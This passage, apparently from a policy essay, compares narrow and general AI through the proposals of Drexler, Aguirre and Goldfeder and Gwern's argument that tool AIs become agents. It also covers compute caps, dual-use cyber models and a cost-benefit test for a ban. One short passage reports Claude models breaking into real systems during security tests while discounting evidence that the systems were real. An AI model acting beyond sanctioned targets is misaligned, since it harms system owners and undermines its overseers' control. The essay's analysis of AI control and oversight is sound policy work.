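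In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes a way to get very broad abilities without building a single all-purpose agent. He starts from the fact that people value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. When somebody needs a new service, other AI services would help interpret the request, design a system, test it and monitor it in use. Some services would improve the methods for building services, so progress could accelerate without any system rewriting itself.

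His example of a safe service is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its only task is still to turn one text into another, so broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals. This suggests that engineers can make up for some weak inference in narrow systems by adding knowledge, much as the knowledge principle predicts, without giving the systems more tasks.

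Dividing the work also helps with safety. Engineers can test each component separately and have independently built systems criticise each other's proposals. Drexler adds that training a system intensively for one bounded task removes spare capacity, because any capacity used for something else lowers its score.

Drexler's proposal doesn't do what Yampolskiy wants, however. Each service may be narrow, but the collection can produce a new service for any domain, and Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean practically the same as "general". He also accepts that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that the services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that they could help criminals. His design does avoid putting every ability inside one system that pursues its own goals.

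Developers have since trained large models on a broad range of material and then adapted each one to many tasks instead, so the general model usually comes before the specialised product. This doesn't undermine Drexler's point about bounded tasks, but it seems to weaken his expectation that separate services would come before general agents.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would forbid or tightly control systems that have high levels of all three, and encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of them or stays under guaranteed human control. Developers of systems with the full combination would face strict liability, while other developers could claim an exemption and face ordinary, fault-based liability.

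| System | Can switch task without redesign | Acts without approval | Liability under Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding model | No | No | Ordinary |
| Robotaxi | No | Yes | Ordinary |
| Highly capable general model that only answers questions | Yes | No | Ordinary |
| Highly capable general agent | Yes | Yes | Strict |

Aguirre and Yampolskiy differ on the third row, because the question-answering model fails Yampolskiy's test. Aguirre's position is easier to reconcile with the AI people already use, but it depends on keeping that model passive. He concedes that this may be hard, because greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

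### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to the idea of general intelligence, including in humans. They argue that evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, since it is not hard to write programs that play far better.

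Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides can be right because they are describing different quantities. Only the much smaller set of problems that come up in a job matters for decisions about deployment. A driver who understands a police traffic break has an ability that Waymo's software lacked in November 2026, even if the driver could never learn to navigate by echo like a bat.

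The paper makes a stronger case against general intelligence as a goal. If breadth has no natural end point, "as general as a person" is an arbitrary target, and a developer might do better to build the best possible system for each important task. The paper also weakens the case for using general intelligence as a deployment threshold, because regulators can test whether a car responds correctly to a closed lane but have no agreed test of generality.

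But the paper is poor support for Yampolskiy. It calls for AI that can quickly learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't, and it proposes measuring progress by how fast the AI learns. Such a system could quickly switch from specialising in proteins to breaking into computers, without being redesigned.

### Where specialised systems still lead

Goldfeder and colleagues support specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern. The problems people care about have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic and physical objects. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can hurt when they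 compete for the same capacity.

General-purpose models have become very good at work that once seemed to need specialists. GPT-6 Astra, which was not built only for physics, solved 49 of 50 research calculations. Specialised systems still have an advantage where the data are unlike text and the answer must be fast or cheap. The AI weather models that beat the physics-based ensemble learned from weather data, and KataGo plays only Go. According to Aguirre, DeepMind's protein-folding system, AlphaFold, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

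A general model can also use a specialised one. A researcher might ask a language model to plan an experiment, and the model might run AlphaFold to predict the protein shapes. If it does this whenever it needs a structure, the pair should be at least as good as AlphaFold alone on proteins and much better at everything else. Excellent narrow systems therefore don't remove the demand for general ones, and may increase it.

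Cost is another reason for that demand. Suppose a company can either train a general model for $1 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 million, or build a separate system for each task at $20 million. The general model is cheaper if there are at least 53 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, the company would pay $2 billion instead of $20 billion. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much a ban on general systems could cost, especially for rare diseases and other small markets where revenue would never cover the cost of a separate system.

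Aguirre suggests a compromise: dividing a limited computing budget about equally between general training and training on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman in its specialty, with nearly human general knowledge to fall back on. This might fix much of the brittleness of older narrow systems, but the system would fail Yampolskiy's test.

### Tools and agents

A system that only advises leaves a person to act. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that, for two reasons, such tools will lose to agents, which act on their own.

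One is speed. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, then making the machine's part instantaneous speeds up the whole process by at most:

1 / h

If a human trader takes up half the time of each decision, an automated trading system can become at most twice as fast, however fast the machine is, and if the trader takes up a tenth, the limit is ten times. The better the machine gets, the more a company gains by removing the person, even if the machine is worse in some other respect. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players used chess programs, the humans at first improved on the programs' choices. From around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided the games.

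Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard question, while a tool has to work with what it receives. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, as a tool does, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool.

The last step assumes the agent learns when not to act, and it compares only performance. An agent that is slightly better on average may also make mistakes no adviser could make. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on superintelligence, likewise points out that AI companies are making their models more agentic because customers want it.

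*Tools want to become agents* gives a shorter argument about an AI tool that has to find the best plan for reaching some goal. The plan should make good use of everything the tool's owner has, and the AI is one of the owner's most useful possessions, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. This is plausible for an open-ended goal such as running a company, but a system that reads mammograms never has to produce such a plan.

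These arguments are a serious problem for anyone relying on general systems that only advise, but much less of a problem for narrow systems, because a narrow system can be an agent. A robotaxi acts on its own thousands of times an hour and still can't do anything except drive. Drexler also distinguishes quick tactical decisions, where competition may force people to hand over control, from strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and there is usually time to consider advice. That is reasonable for a government planning over years, but less reassuring for a company whose rivals let AI set prices and launch products within hours.

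### Problems that may need broad understanding

Some tasks that look narrow turn out to need general knowledge. Aguirre says a fairly small system can drive well most of the time, but the last step to safety takes extensive knowledge of the world. Waymo's use of Gemini for rare scenes supports him. Drexler's translator shows how a system with such knowledge could still be narrow in what it does, but somebody has to build the general knowledge first, and it is unclear who could do so under a strict ban.

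Replacing general systems with narrow ones is harder in research. Yampolskiy wants narrow systems to cure specific diseases, but predicting a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug. If that step takes a tenth of the total time, an instant answer shortens the work by a tenth. Scientists still have to decide which protein matters, notice an odd result in another field and run the trials. Narrow systems could speed up many of these steps, and Aguirre argues that people can do the rest, since the world already has physicists and biologists who would use better tools.

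He admits that cures would come later this way and calls the delay a real drawback. But he argues that people can build AGI later if it turns out to be safe, whereas they may be unable to undo a disaster. The same reasoning favours waiting before an irreversible investment. It is sound, but it overlooks that some benefits are permanently lost during the delay. Someone who dies of cancer in that time gets nothing from a cure that arrives ten years later.

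### A line that inspectors can enforce

Yampolskiy's test is easy to apply to Deep Blue but harder with a new model, because inspectors would have to decide how much retraining counts as redesign. A company could also restrict a general model to one task, sell it as narrow, and remove the restriction later.

Aguirre would measure computation instead, because only a few companies make the necessary chips and the machines that produce them. He proposes capping the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations, and the rate at which a model runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. Chips could enforce the limits with security features like those that lock a stolen phone. Governments would have to agree on the limits, starting with the United States and China.

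Computation is much easier to measure than generality, but they are not the same. When Aguirre proposed his cap on computation in March 2025, it was higher than the total used for any existing model, so it would have allowed every general-purpose system of the time. The cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licensing to steer companies away from AGI.

The cap on computation would also have to fall over time. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance shrank by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's performance in five years with about a hundredth of the computation (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), so a limit of 10²⁷ would allow what had once taken almost 10²⁹. He accepts that a fixed limit wouldn't be useful for long if the most capable systems improved at the same pace.

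### When the skill is the danger

A narrow system can be dangerous because it is good at its task. Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier, even if it did nothing else and took no actions, because it could help somebody make a biological weapon. Such a system might still pass every accuracy test and stay within its operating limits.

Companies already have to decide whether to restrict AI systems because of their skill at computer security. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its strongest models for cybersecurity. Those models are general-purpose, so the decision isn't evidence about narrow systems as such, but this one skill was enough to justify it. A program trained only to find flaws in software would raise the same problem, because defenders could use it to repair the flaws and attackers could use it to exploit them. Making the program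 better at finding flaws would help both.

A head start for defenders can greatly reduce how long flaws stay open to attack. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws and defenders can repair 100 a week. If everyone gets the model at once, the flaws stay open for an average of five weeks each, or 5,000 flaw-weeks in total. If defenders get it eight weeks earlier, only 200 flaws remain when attackers receive it, and these stay open for an average of one week. The total falls by 96%, to 200 flaw-weeks. This assumes that users install the repairs and that no attacker gets a similar model elsewhere in the meantime.

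Restricting access to a model doesn't protect against the model's own errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that were skilled enough to break into real systems during security tests but discounted evidence that the systems were real.

A company can also withhold its whole range of new models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends partly on how developers train and test a model, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

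Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). According to the same passage, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Chinese models are rarely more than a year behind. A voluntary delay can therefore give defenders some weeks or months, but keeping a skill from becoming available would take a rule that binds Anthropic's rivals too.

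### What each side would have to show

A simple comparison brings out where the two sides differ. Let *B* be the total benefit that AI could bring, and *s* the share that narrow systems could deliver. Let *p* be the chance that general superintelligence causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *e* the share of that risk that a ban would remove. The ban is worth its cost if:

e × p × L > (1 − s) × B

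Suppose narrow systems could deliver 80% of the benefit of general ones, and a catastrophe would do harm equal to 100 times the total benefit. A ban on general systems that worked perfectly would then be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it were above 0.2%. Yampolskiy puts the odds of extinction above 99%, but under these assumptions a far lower probability would justify his policy.

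The case for the ban depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the ban removes a tenth of it, the ban is still worthwhile. It isn't worthwhile if it removes only a fiftieth because development moves to countries or companies that ignore the ban.

Supporters of narrow systems would therefore have to show that *s* is high and *e* is more than trivial. To estimate *s*, they could list benefits that people want, such as treatments for particular diseases, and work out which ones specialised systems and human experts could achieve, at what cost and how much later. AlphaFold is a good example, but one example can't support a claim about most conceivable benefits. To estimate *e*, they could give inspectors unfamiliar models and see whether the inspectors agree on which ones are narrow.

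Supporters of general systems would have to show either that important benefits are out of reach without them or that the risk is very small. To show that the risk is very small, they would need tests that predict how a system behaves in circumstances its developers didn't plan for, and a way to stop the system that works even when it is more capable than the people trying to stop it. Success on many tasks isn't enough, because a highly skilled system can still misjudge its situation.

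A hospital choosing software to read mammograms has to find out whether the software misses cancers, but it doesn't have to wait for the debate over general AI to be settled. Software built only to read mammograms passes Yampolskiy's test, and people who want general AI have no reason to object to it.
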